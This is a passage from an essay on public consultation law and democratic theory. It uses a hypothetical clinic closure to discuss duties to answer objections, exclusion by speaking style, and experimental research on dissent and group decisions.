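English judges reached a similar duty without the philosophy. In the 1980s the London borough of Brent decided to close two schools, and a judge, Hodgson, quashed the decision because the council had not consulted properly, particularly with the parents. UK Human Rights Blog's *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court* (2014) traces the rules he applied to the barrister on the case, Stephen Sedley. Lawyers call them the Gunning principles, after the claimant, or the Sedley criteria:

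- The body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
- It must give enough reasons for the proposal to let people consider it and respond intelligently.
- It must allow enough time for that.
- It must conscientiously take the product of the consultation into account when it makes its final decision.

The Court of Appeal endorsed the principles in several later cases, including one in 1999 about the closure of a home for disabled people. The UK Supreme Court also endorsed them in *Moseley*, the Haringey case, where Lord Wilson found it hard to see how anyone could reject or improve on them (Legal Action Group's *R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC [2014] UKSC 56*).

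Under *Moseley*, the duty to give reasons can also extend to options a council has discarded. The council may consult on the option it prefers, but fairness can require it to mention the alternatives and explain why it rejected them. The lawyer Mathew Purchase concluded that many bodies would now have to say considerably more about alternatives than lawyers had previously thought. Local Government Lawyer's *Haringey Council Tax Benefit consultation unlawful, Supreme Court rules* reported that although the claimants won, the judges declined to order a new consultation because it would have been disproportionate. A court can therefore find that a council consulted unfairly and still leave its decision in place.

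The Gunning principles require the body to consider objections but do not explicitly require it to answer each one. American law goes further for federal regulations. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that proposes a rule must publish it, accept written comments and consider them before it issues the final version. Courts have read into this a duty to respond, and the US Supreme Court said in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that the agency must consider and respond to "significant comments". An appeals court had explained in *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977) that a comment needs an answer if it raises a relevant point that would require a change to the rule if the agency accepted it. Under that test, the agency does not have to answer speculation with no stated basis.

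Failure to meet this duty can stop a major regulation. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the US Supreme Court suspended a plan by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to cut air pollution that drifts across state borders. The agency had designed the plan for 23 states, and commenters had asked whether it would still make sense if some of them dropped out. Five justices thought the EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned reply. The four dissenters doubted that anyone had put the objection clearly enough to require one. Neither side thought the duty to reply depended on how many people had raised the objection.

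The Aarhus Convention of 1998, a treaty on environmental decisions that covers most of Europe, requires its members to take "due account" of the outcome of public participation when they decide, for example, whether to license a power station. They must also publish the decision with the reasons and considerations behind it. The committee that monitors compliance has said that these duties do not give the public a veto.

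### Why one letter can be enough

All three duties depend on the content of an objection, not on how many people make it. If one respondent points out that the new clinic stands on a flood plain, the council has to deal with the flood risk, and 500 more letters about it would not change that risk. One good reply also answers everyone who made the point. Jefford, the judge in the Rotherham case, said that a consultation is not a vote. If the duties grew with the number of objectors, it would become one, and only the people who happened to respond would have a vote.

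The number of people who raise a point can still be evidence. If 400 patients say they travel by bus, the council learns something about the effects of the move that it could not learn from one letter. It would be foolish to omit that figure, as the officers' report in Rotherham omitted the figures on closure. But the council should then explain how it will get those 400 people to the clinic, instead of weighing them against 620 others.

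If the duty to give reasons depends on what an objection says, it favours people who can turn a grievance into a point that an official recognises as relevant. This bias is also one of the main objections to the ideal of calm argument.

It also affects what a council may leave to an AI tool. Decision-makers have always relied on summaries, and English courts accept this within limits. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal rejected the idea that a minister counts as knowing whatever the department's officials know. Sedley, by then a judge, held in the main judgment that the minister did not have to read everything but had to know enough to make an informed decision.

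By that reasoning, whether the summary includes the important objections should matter more than whether a person or a language model wrote it. A tool that reliably reports the point about the flood plain helps councillors consider it, but if the tool omits the point and nobody else reads the letter, they have not considered it at all. Rotherham's decision stood despite its misleading report partly because two councillors testified that they had read everything, and few people could say that about 64,600 responses. In the United States a challenger would probably have a simpler task, since the agency publishes its replies and a missing answer is visible whether a person or a model overlooked the comment.

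### Whether governments answer

*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) examined what happened after people commented on EPA rules. Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether a whole rule changed, which is a crude measure for a document that may contain hundreds of separate requirements. Fan and Yao split the rules into individual obligations, such as a deadline, a pollution limit or a duty to report. They used language models to find the obligations and match comments to the obligations they addressed, and checked samples of both steps by hand.

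The study covered 36 rulemakings between 2010 and 2022, with 70,075 analysable comments. In the 29 rulemakings that yielded usable results, the EPA proposed 12,243 obligations. Commenters addressed 684 of these, or 5.6%, although the matching method may have missed some. The agency revised 69.0% of the 168 obligations that drew five or more commenters, compared with 51.5% of the rest.

The gap became smaller and statistically inconclusive when Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, so it may not be evidence of responsiveness. Rules that attract many comments may simply be the ones agencies rewrite most. Most revisions affected obligations nobody had commented on, so they must have had other causes, such as lawsuits, second thoughts on technical points or review by the White House budget office.

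Opposing comments did not seem to influence the EPA more than supporting ones. The EPA revised 62.3% of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3% of those that at least one commenter supported, a difference that could be due to chance. Some obligations are in both groups, which makes the comparison less clear. Fan and Yao take the result as evidence against the idea that agencies add up preferences. The same pattern would appear whether an agency judged each comment by its content or ignored comments altogether.

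Fan and Yao also found that, among the heavily discussed obligations that changed, organisations made up most of the commenters on 13 of the 15 that the EPA merely reworded and on 57 of the 100 that it changed in substance. This does not show that individuals had more influence. The public data do not include organisations' names, so Fan and Yao inferred them from the titles of the comments. Under a stricter method, organisations were in the majority on only four of 111 obligations. They conclude that the main inequality comes earlier, in who has the time and expertise to find the clause that matters and contest it before the deadline.

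The audit measures changes to the text of rules, but an agency's legal duty is to reply to comments. It can comply fully by rejecting an objection and explaining why in the document that accompanies the final rule. Fan and Yao cite Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no responsive change to the rule. Some of those references may be excellent answers and others may be polite formulas, and a researcher would have to read the replies and judge their reasoning to tell which.

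In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) looked for replies in three national consultations on AI. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. Colombia's science ministry took responses for just over a week, until 6 February 2024, and published its final AI roadmap six days later. In it, the ministry credited citizens with improving the roadmap, but it kept the structure and content of the draft and did not mark any changes. When Aaronson and Moreno asked, the ministry replied that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and used the relevant ones, which respondents had no way to check.

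The American consultation concerned AI models whose developers publish the "weights", the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The head of the responsible agency said in a speech that the agency had "listened to concerns", but did not say what they were, and the agency's report did not show how the comments had influenced it. The agency was preparing a report for the White House, not a regulation, so the duty to answer significant comments did not apply in the way it does to the EPA's rules. A government can often avoid that duty by consulting on a strategy instead of a regulation.

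Australia did more, publishing an interim response five months after its consultation closed. The response set out what people had said and what Australia would do about their concerns, including creating a temporary group of expert advisers. Australia took up suggestions from the software company Salesforce, an insurers' association and an anonymous individual.

Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless conclude that none of the three governments was "responsive", because none really changed its policies in response to the comments. This seems too harsh on Australia, since by their own account submissions there helped to bring about the expert group. Their test is also closer to Arnstein's than to Habermas's. If objectors are owed an answer, Australia went a long way towards giving one, while Colombia and the United States left respondents unable to tell whether anyone had weighed what they wrote.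 Public expectations are low in any case. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that on average only 32% of people in its member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

### The bus and the closed mind

The 30 people who reported that no bus reaches the new clinic on Sundays are not strictly objectors, so the argument from legitimacy would apply to them only if the council did nothing and they complained. The Gunning principles apply immediately, because the council must consider all responses to the consultation, hostile or not. Their point is specific, easy to check, and would change the plan if true. The council could answer it by paying for a Sunday bus, by explaining that the clinic will be closed on Sundays anyway, or by deciding that a bus for a handful of patients costs too much and offering them taxis. Saying only "We received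 30 comments about transport" would not answer it. The council would owe an answer even if only one person had raised the point.

The 60 respondents who say that the council has already decided are making an allegation about the process. It is serious in English law because a council that has closed its mind is no longer consulting at a formative stage. One respondent with a copy of a signed building contract would have a stronger case than 60 who only suspect that the decision has been made, but the council should answer the suspicion too.

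The council cannot do so by repeating that it has an open mind, because that is the statement they disbelieve. Gutmann and Thompson say that citizens may rely on experts if they have some independent basis for trusting them, such as a record of sound judgement or checks by other people with a reason to be critical. The council could offer a similar basis by publishing the contracts it has signed and their signing dates, saying which parts of the plan are still open, and listing any earlier proposals that it dropped after a consultation. If there are none, that would also help the 60 judge how open the council is to changing its plans.

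## Exclusion by the way people speak and write

Someone who writes to the council that "the forecast understates demand" can expect a reply, but a neighbour who has noticed the same fault and writes that the council has no idea what life is like here probably can't. The American political theorist Iris Marion Young analysed this problem in her essay "Communication and the Other" (1996) and her book *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000).

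### External and internal exclusion

External exclusion, in Young's terms, means keeping people out of a discussion altogether. *Public Reason that Speaks to People* (Chambers, 2007) quotes her examples, including participatory processes with fewer women than men, fewer working-class people than professionals, and hardly any people with disabilities. Internal exclusion happens to people who take part, when others ignore what they say, patronise them, or find their way of talking too silly to consider. Rotherham's easy-read questionnaire and trained helpers addressed external exclusion but could not change how anyone read the answers.

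Deliberative democrats had hoped to keep wealth and rank out of a discussion by letting only arguments count. Young replied that this rule creates a privilege of its own, because people expect an argument to be orderly and unemotional. *Deliberation as dispassionate and disembodied*, from Internet: Knowledge and Community, quotes her as writing that the norms of deliberation "tend falsely to identify objectivity with calm and absence of emotional expression". Yamagishi (2022) explains that in Young's account these norms combine with stereotypes, such as the hysterical woman or the immigrant who demands rights but neglects duties, and discourage the people stereotyped from speaking.

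In *Against Deliberation*, Lynn Sanders (1997) admitted that opposing deliberation "seems irrational", but argued that it favours citizens who have learned and practised the kind of argument that others recognise as reasonable. These citizens persuade people whether or not they are right. Expecting calm, general, well-formed speech therefore means expecting everyone to speak as the advantaged already do. She thought better arguments couldn't solve this, because listeners are often unaware of the prejudice that makes them discount a speaker. She drew on studies of juries, and Fung (2007) writes in *Democratic Theory and Political Science* that jury deliberations often reflect gender and social biases.

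Sanders proposed testimony as an alternative, in which people state their own perspective in their own words and others have a duty to hear it, without looking for common ground first. A written consultation is already close to this, since respondents don't have to persuade one another. But an official then has to turn the testimony into themes and findings, and may do so in the style that Sanders objected to.

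### What greeting, rhetoric and stories add to argument

Young wanted to keep argument and add three other forms of communication to it: greeting, rhetoric and narrative.

Young uses "greeting", or public acknowledgement, to mean recognising particular people as part of the discussion before trying to convince them of anything. Chambers recalls wondering what this had to do with the serious business of democracy. Young's answer, which draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, is that people who offer reasons "must also explicitly acknowledge the others whom they aim to persuade", because listeners can't tell from even a good argument whether the speaker feels answerable to them. The council could greet patients who depend on buses by naming them in the consultation document as people who may lose from the move. But greeting people takes little effort, and a council can do it even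 if it intends to ignore them.

Rhetoric covers how people say things, including tone, humour, imagery and emotion. Many philosophers have distrusted it, and Kant called it the art of "deceiving by means of beautiful illusion". Chambers finds three replies in Young's work. First, calm speech is often a rhetorical device too, because it makes a self-interested claim sound neutral. Second, people who try to separate neutral speech from rhetoric mostly fault speakers from less powerful groups. Third, a speaker who wants to move a particular audience has to think about what that audience needs and cares about, which a "neutral" speaker can neglect. Chambers believes the third point influenced deliberative theory most.

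Narrative helps where people lack the shared premises that an argument needs. In a 1996 essay, Young imagines students in wheelchairs who ask their university to pay for removing obstacles. Other students may accept that everyone should have an equal chance and still not see what the obstacles are. The disabled students can show them by describing an ordinary day. Stories can also explain why something matters to people, as when the Lakota tell other South Dakotans what the Black Hills mean to them, which an argument based on the land's market value would miss.

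### Knowledge that comes with a social position

Young also thinks that the people these habits exclude know things that others need. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, the third chapter of her book, she describes social groups by their position relative to others, especially in power and resources. Members of a group may disagree about politics and feel they have little in common. A woman who cares for her mother and has no car is in such a position whether or not she thinks of herself as a "carer".

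According to Young, people in different positions know how their own position relates to others and roughly what those other positions are. They also have views on their society's history and how that society works, especially as it affects them, and they have experience of their physical surroundings. The carer may know things that would mostly be missing from a council's files, such as how receptionists treat patients who arrive late, what happened after the last surgery closed, and which kerb stops a wheelchair.

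Young considers it "notoriously unreliable" for an official to imagine other people's perspectives without consulting them. People who try to set aside their own position can't tell which of its assumptions they have kept, so they need others to question them. People with power need this most, because they can make their own experience the norm for everyone. Young borrows an example from the philosopher Susan Wendell, in which people with disabilities describe the biases built into their surroundings and everyone learns to see those surroundings differently.

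Young denies that disadvantaged people are "epistemically privileged", that is, better judges than others because of their position. They too may exaggerate, misunderstand the causes of a problem or blame the wrong people. The carer's account of the clinic therefore needs checking, and so does the manager's.

Some critics feared that claims people make as members of a group would divide citizens into selfish camps. The political theorist Jean Elshtain, for example, thought such claims destroyed any commitment to a common good. Young answers that people who address a wider public have to appeal to fairness, because "I want this" convinces nobody else. Where interests conflict, she would rather have the discussion reveal the conflict than have people suppress their grievances for the sake of someone else's idea of the common good. A summary report stating that "everyone wants high-quality local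 care" could hide such a conflict.

Young supports her claim about knowledge mainly with examples, and how much the claim matters in a given consultation depends on whether anyone there knows something relevant. In *Epistemic Justice and Decolonial Intersectional Futures in Deliberative Democracy*, for example, Slaviero (2025) argues that the consultation on Norway's Education Act systematically excluded the knowledge of the Sámi, the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia. Knowledge of how Sámi children learn is relevant to a law about schools.

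### One response about the clinic

Suppose that the council's case for closing the clinic rests on low attendance, and that one of the 290 opponents writes this:

> I bring my mum every fortnight. In March the bus never came and we got there 20 minutes late and the girl on the desk said too late, book again. So it goes down that we never turned up. Then you lot say nobody uses the place!! Now its two buses. You are late for one thing and then your late for everything, there isnt a word for it. You should be ashamed.

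This contains a good objection. If the clinic records patients it turns away as patients who never came, its figures understate demand, particularly among people who travel by bus. The two-bus journey would make the problem worse.

A hurried reader could easily miss the fault this response reveals in the attendance figures. "You should be ashamed" makes the response look like an outburst, so it goes under "general opposition". The story concerns one missed appointment in March, which seems too little to set against a year of figures. The reader may skip the sentence about being late for everything because it fits no theme, although it describes how one delay disrupts a whole day of buses, paid shifts and caring for her mother. If the surgeon had noticed the same fault, she might have written, "The attendance figures omit patients refused for lateness and therefore understate demand." An official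 would recognise that as a challenge to the evidence.

The official doesn't have to accept the daughter's conclusion. LSE's *Why it's bad for democracy when we ignore the voices we would rather not hear* (2019) uses the word "uptake" for the fair consideration that should follow inclusion, which includes critical examination. Here, that might take one phone call to ask how the clinic records late arrivals. If the clinic lists them separately, the objection about the figures fails, but the one about the buses remains.

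In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the British philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's identity. An official commits this injustice if he sees missing apostrophes in a consultation response, decides that the writer is uneducated and therefore doubts her account, even without knowing her name. If he skims the response because there are 400 more to read before Friday, her objection is also lost, but no prejudice is involved. Training officials about prejudice would help only in the first case, while the second calls for more time or more readers.

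Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a gap in a society's shared concepts puts people at an unfair disadvantage in making sense of their own experience. Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly molested her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had to state why she had left. She had no name for what had happened, so she gave "personal" reasons and lost the claim. She and other women later settled on the term "sexual harassment". Even a perfect summary of a thousand such forms would have listed only personal reasons and left out the harassment.

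Often the people concerned do have a word, but their listeners have never learned it. Pottle (2024), in *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation*, blames this partly on the mass media, whose bias towards advantaged groups shapes what everybody else understands before any discussion begins. He concludes that even the fairest rules of debate would leave marginalised citizens at a disadvantage. Lupia and Norton (2017), in *Inequality is Always in the Room*, likewise argue that language brings inequality into discussions whose procedures look equal. A council consulting on a clinic can't reform the media first, but it can ask a few carers what is missing from its list of themes.

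The daughter's letter is an invented example. It can show how a reader might miss a sound objection, but how often this happens has to be measured. Mahajan's Canadian study, for example, measured how the length and tone of responses relate to their treatment in AI-assisted summaries.

### An experiment on who speaks and who has influence

Some of the best experimental evidence on internal exclusion concerns conversation. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, put 470 students and local residents into 94 groups of five at two sites in the United States. They randomly varied the number of women in each group, from none to five, and whether the group had to decide by majority or unanimously.

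The members knew they would later earn money by doing a task. First they had to agree on the "most just" way to share their earnings, anything from no redistribution to equal pay for all. They also had to consider how their choice would work in society at large. They talked for 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot. Each person's microphone recorded a separate track, so the researchers could measure how long everyone spoke. Afterwards the members privately named the most influential person in their group.

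With equal participation, each member would have taken 20% of the talking time. The table gives the averages in the mixed groups.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: average man | Majority rule: average woman | Unanimous rule: average man | Unanimous rule: average woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
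| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke far less than the men around her, but the gap was small and statistically inconclusive when the group had to be unanimous. Karpowitz and colleagues suggest that making every vote decisive also leads people to expect everyone to contribute. Requiring unanimity protects anyone who is outnumbered, including men. A lone man took almost 29% of the speaking time under that rule. Men spoke significantly more than women in five of the eight combinations, and women did not speak significantly more than men in any of them.

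Influence followed a similar pattern. Where women were outnumbered, a woman came first in the influence vote in 13% of groups under majority rule and 25% under unanimity, compared with slightly more than a quarter expected by chance. In majority-rule groups with only one woman, she never came first. Where women were in the majority, a woman came first in 73% of groups under majority rule and 53% under unanimity, compared with roughly 70% expected by chance.

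These results support Sanders's claim that an equal right to speak does not lead to equal speech. Women's views on redistribution did not explain the gap, nor did the possibility that others had already made their point. But each combination had only six to ten groups, all the participants were white, and nobody chaired the discussions. The researchers had also expected women to speak as much as men in majority-rule groups with three women, but those groups had the largest gap of any under majority rule.

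The experiment is weaker evidence for testimonial injustice. People who talked more got more influence votes, and once the researchers accounted for talking time, the remaining difference between men and women was small and inconclusive. The women seem to have lost influence mainly because they spoke less, and to a much smaller extent because listeners discounted what they said. Young's point about style remains largely untested, since the researchers measured how long people spoke and not how they spoke.

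A group's gender balance can also change what people talk about. In a later analysis, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert (2013) found that when majority-rule groups included more women, the women were more likely to mention children, families and the poor, and the groups made more generous decisions. Silence can therefore remove considerations from a discussion even if nobody sets out to suppress them.

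This applies more directly to a council's public workshops than to the letters it receives. Letter writers cannot be interrupted, but people who expect to have little influence may write only a short letter, or none. In workshops, a council could require a table of one woman and four men to agree unanimously on the points it reports. It should not require this of every table, because unanimity would favour the man at a table of four women and one man.

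### Objections to rhetoric and stories

Rhetoric and stories can mislead. A letter about a frail mother moves readers more than a table of bus times, but a campaigner could invent her. Even true stories can be untypical. Young acknowledged the danger of manipulation but replied that arguments deceive people too, and that the remedy for both is criticism from others in the discussion. That works less well in a written consultation, where respondents don't see one another's stories in time to dispute them. *Rhetoric and the Public Sphere* finds a general form of this worry in Plato's view that speech to a mass public can't be a dialogue. Checking is then left to officials, who may be tempted to check only the stories they dislike.

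In *Deliberative Democracy and Beyond*, John Dryzek would admit greeting, rhetoric and storytelling, along with argument, as long as they do not coerce anyone and can connect the particular to the general. The daughter's letter meets both conditions, because its insults threaten nobody and her missed appointment points to a general fault in how the clinic counts patients. A letter that asked only for her mother to be seen first would fail the second condition, because it would give other people no reason to care about the clinic's future.

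Dryzek later came to doubt tests that approve or reject whole categories of rhetoric. He notes that preferring "bridging" rhetoric, which reaches people of a different outlook, to "bonding" rhetoric, which rallies those who already agree, seems sensible but sometimes gives misleading results. Carers, for instance, might need to rally one another before any of them dares to address the council. He therefore looks at the effect on the whole system of public discussion, and Knops, in *Rhetoric and Deliberation*, summarises the new test as accepting any speech that promotes deliberation. The new test is more flexible, but a lie that started a useful debate might pass it, and an official sorting letters can't know their eventual effects. The older test is therefore more practical for sorting responses.

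Defenders of deliberative democracy also say that they never banned passion or stories. Habermas's rules let participants express attitudes, desires and needs. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), Gutmann and Thompson discuss a 1993 speech by Carol Moseley Braun, then the only Black member of the US Senate. The Senate had just voted 52 to 48 to keep considering a proposal to renew a patent on an emblem containing the Confederate flag. After her furious speech against the proposal, the Senate reversed its decision by 75 to 25.

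This is a fair defence of the theory, but it helps the daughter less. Young also worried about unstated expectations, and an official can endorse Habermas's rules while filing every angry letter under "general opposition". Another reply is that stories have a place in deliberation but can't justify a decision. The council could not defend keeping the clinic open by telling taxpayers that councillors had been moved by a letter. Young could accept this, because she never proposed abandoning argument. Wu (2022), in *論審議的多元溝通模式* (on the plural modes of communication in deliberation), argues that rhetoric and narrative which meet minimum standards can be useful at several stages of deliberation. In the clinic case, the daughter's story would show officials what to investigate, and the attendance records would show councillors how much it matters.

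Linking emotional speech with women or ethnic minorities also risks reinforcing the stereotypes that Young wanted to overcome. Many carers write dry, precise letters, and some surgeons speak angrily and at length. An official who expects disadvantaged people to tell stories may overlook a carer who sends a spreadsheet.

### What the well-placed sceptic gains

Young's argument, like Arnstein's, protects people in disadvantaged social positions, whatever they think of the proposal. The low-paid cleaner, for example, may know more than anyone about when the new clinic needs to be open. The 60 people who think the council has already decided benefit from the argument if their social position makes officials less likely to believe them. In a 2001 article, Young also considered activists who refuse to deliberate at all.

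The surgeon gains little beyond the general rule that readers should not judge a claim by its tone, which helps her if she writes a letter in anger. Officials already understand her vocabulary and are more likely to give her too much credit than too little. The same is true of a retired accountant who distrusts the council's forecasts and says so in four numbered paragraphs. He may be the only person in town who doubts the figures, and his neighbours may find him tiresome, but neither puts him at a social disadvantage. If the council has a special reason to listen to him, it is that he might be right.

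## What dissent adds to a group's judgement

A retired accountant who doubts a council's forecasts may be neither poor nor powerless, but if he is right and nobody listens, the council will make a worse decision. Many writers defend dissent on this ground. They care about what a group can learn from its critics, so in their view a rich man with a good objection has as strong a claim to a hearing as a poor one.

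### Mill on the uses of an opponent

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that when governments or majorities silence an opinion they dislike, that opinion may be true, and that people who suppress it because they feel certain are assuming they cannot be wrong. He gave the example of the Athenians, who felt certain enough to execute Socrates for impiety.

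Mill thought that more often each side has part of the truth. Educated people in the eighteenth century admired civilisation, and Rousseau attacked it. Mill considered Rousseau further from the truth overall than they were, but thought he had noticed what they had missed. Similarly, the daughter who wrote about her mother's missed appointment could be right about the attendance figures even if she was wrong about keeping the clinic open.

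A dissenter can be useful even when entirely wrong. Mill argued that people who never have to defend a true belief forget the reasons for it and eventually what it means, until they hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". He wanted them to hear the opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them", because teachers who repeat an opponent's case seldom do it justice. If a true belief had no opponents, he thought people should imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find.

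A council that files an objection unread loses the benefits Mill described as surely as if it had banned the objection, even though the objector can still write to the local newspaper. Mill never had to say which opponents deserve the closest reading, so he is less help to an official who has 290 objections and two days.

### Conformity and group polarisation

Critics often keep quiet even when nobody censors them. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Why Societies Need Dissent* (2003), gives two reasons why people go along with a group. They treat other people's opinions as evidence, and they want other people to think well of them. An official who privately doubts the attendance figures may decide that six colleagues can't all be mistaken, or that voicing her doubts would make her unpopular. Either way, her colleagues never learn what she knows. Speaking up would benefit the others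 but hurt her, so Sunstein expects groups to hear less dissent than would be good for them.

Like-minded people also tend to become more extreme in their shared view after discussing it, which psychologists call group polarisation. In 2005 Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie had residents of Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups. They did the same in conservative Colorado Springs. After the discussions, the Boulder residents were more liberal and the Colorado Springs residents more conservative, even when they gave their opinions privately. Opinions within the groups had also become more alike. One explanation is that members of a group that leans one way mostly hear arguments for that side.

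Discussion does not always push a group towards the extremes. Deliberative polls mix people of different opinions and provide moderators and balanced briefings, and their organisers have not found a consistent shift of this kind. People who write to a consultation separately are also fairly safe from it, but the council officers who read the responses may not be if they all helped to draw up the plan and discuss the objections only with one another.

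### Choosing a pilot

Even people who want to share what they know often fail to. Psychologists study this with a "hidden profile", a task in which each member of a group has only some of the facts, and those facts point to the wrong answer. The group can find the right answer only by combining what its members know.

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) used such a task to test whether disagreement helps. The researchers asked students in Munich to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while A, B and D each had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six points about each candidate. The researchers showed everyone all the good points of A, B and D, and divided the bad ones among the three members of each group. For C, they showed everyone the bad points and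 divided up most of the good ones. Each student therefore saw three good and three bad points for C, but four good and two bad for each rival. In trials beforehand, 87% of students who read all the points chose C, compared with 11% of those who read a partial list.

The students studied their sheets, wrote down which candidate they preferred and handed everything in. The researchers used those preferences to form groups of three, which had to agree on one candidate. They analysed 135 groups.

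| Members' position before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All had read the full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups did better when their members disagreed, even if nobody began with the right answer. Recordings suggest this was because they talked longer and shared more of the facts. Groups with dissent talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, while groups that started in agreement talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. In one group that started in agreement, the members told each other whom they preferred and stopped, without mentioning any facts. It made no difference to the result whether one member disagreed with the other two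 or all three disagreed with each other.

The benefit of mistaken dissent is modest, however. Disagreement among people who were all wrong raised groups' accuracy only to the level of chance, which was 25%, and the result was only just statistically significant. Groups did much better with a member who favoured the right candidate, even though that person had no more information than the others and could not prove the case alone. But the researchers had to build these groups around the few students who already preferred C, and those students may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as being more persuasive.

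Knowing what other people prefer can make decisions worse. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, describe experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, who told some student participants which candidates the other members of their group supposedly favoured. Of those participants, 28% found the best answer, compared with 61% of those who heard nothing about preferences. When real groups met face to face, 40% succeeded if they discussed the facts before stating their preferences, and 7% if they began with preferences. The summary report of a consultation often begins with preferences, such as "62% supported the proposal". If councillors react as these students did, a report that began with facts, such as those about the Sunday bus and the attendance records, would help them more.

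### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

Some organisations try to get the benefits of dissent by appointing someone to disagree. The Catholic Church did this in 1587, when it created the office of devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. It gave up the traditional office in 1983, but later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against making her a saint.

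The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an appointed critic could replace a real one. She describes two experiments on this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the earlier one, participants in groups of four, separated by partitions, used computers to discuss how much to pay an injured person. The messages they read were scripted. Every participant had chosen a low sum and learned that two of the others agreed. The fourth member argued for a high sum in the same words each time, for some participants out of conviction and for others because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate.

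Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere opponent considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more thoughts in favour of their own position.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, asked whether a devil's advocate would work better if the others knew what she really thought. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed the same dissenting comments in every group. She appeared either as a sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate. In the devil's advocate groups, the others believed that she agreed with her assigned arguments, believed that she disagreed with them, or did not know her view. Participants then wrote down as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more solutions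 and better ones. Results did not differ among the three kinds of devil's advocate, so asking someone to argue for what she already believed was enough to remove the benefit.

Nemeth suggests that people take a critic more seriously when she shows the courage to disagree, and that there is no point in trying to change the mind of someone who is playing a part. The "sincere" dissenter was also following a script, so her effect depended on the participants believing her. This result supports Mill's preference for hearing arguments from people who hold them more than it supports his advice to invent opponents when there are none. A section on "possible concerns" in a council report, written by the officers who want the move, may therefore persuade councillors less than the accountant's own four paragraphs. But Nemeth and colleagues measured thoughts and lists of solutions, and a person who thinks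 of more solutions does not necessarily choose a better one.

Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, did measure decisions. They found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely, but also reported more personal friction. The two sets of results are compatible, since an appointed critic may be better than none but worse than someone who really disagrees. A council whose consultation draws no objections would have some reason to appoint a critic.

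### How well these findings hold up

The best-established result is that groups do badly on hidden profiles, problems in which the information needed to identify the best option is divided among the members. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus found that 83% of groups chose the best option when everyone had all the information, but only 18% did when it was divided. Other researchers have replicated this many times. Nicholson and colleagues cite a review of 65 such studies, in which groups that pooled more of their members' unique information made better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

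The evidence that dissent solves the problem is less consistent. Stasser and Titus expected it to, but 12% of their groups with conflicting information succeeded, against 24% of groups whose members all had information favouring the same wrong option. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think the test failed because giving people conflicting information did not reliably make them disagree. At most 15 of the 57 groups had the pattern of opinion that Stasser and Titus wanted. In a 2002 study by Brodbeck and others, half the groups succeeded when all three members disagreed, but 5% did when one member dissented. The effect of a lone dissenter matters most here, and one experiment found a clear benefit while a similar one found almost none.

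Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey reported in 2002 that genuine disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for evidence that supported their views. This agrees with Nemeth's results from a different laboratory. In another experiment, summarised by Nicholson and colleagues, each member of a group had to argue for a different candidate. The members shared more of the information that only they had, but they chose no better.

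Research on work teams is less encouraging. *The paradox of team conflict revisited* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 268 samples of teams to compare their levels of conflict with their performance. Disagreement about the work itself was associated with slightly worse performance (a correlation of −0.09), and personal conflict with considerably worse performance (−0.28). The results for disagreement about the work varied widely, with a range for most situations of −0.48 to 0.30, so in some teams it was associated with better performance.

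These studies can't show that disagreement caused the harm, because teams that are failing may argue more. The link was also stronger where arguments about work tended to occur alongside personal ones. A written consultation avoids some of that friction, since the accountant doesn't have to share an office with the people he criticises. But it also loses the discussion through which dissent helped the groups in Munich, which improved by talking longer and bringing up more facts. A letter has that effect only if an official who reads it looks for more information.

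### Two reports about a bus

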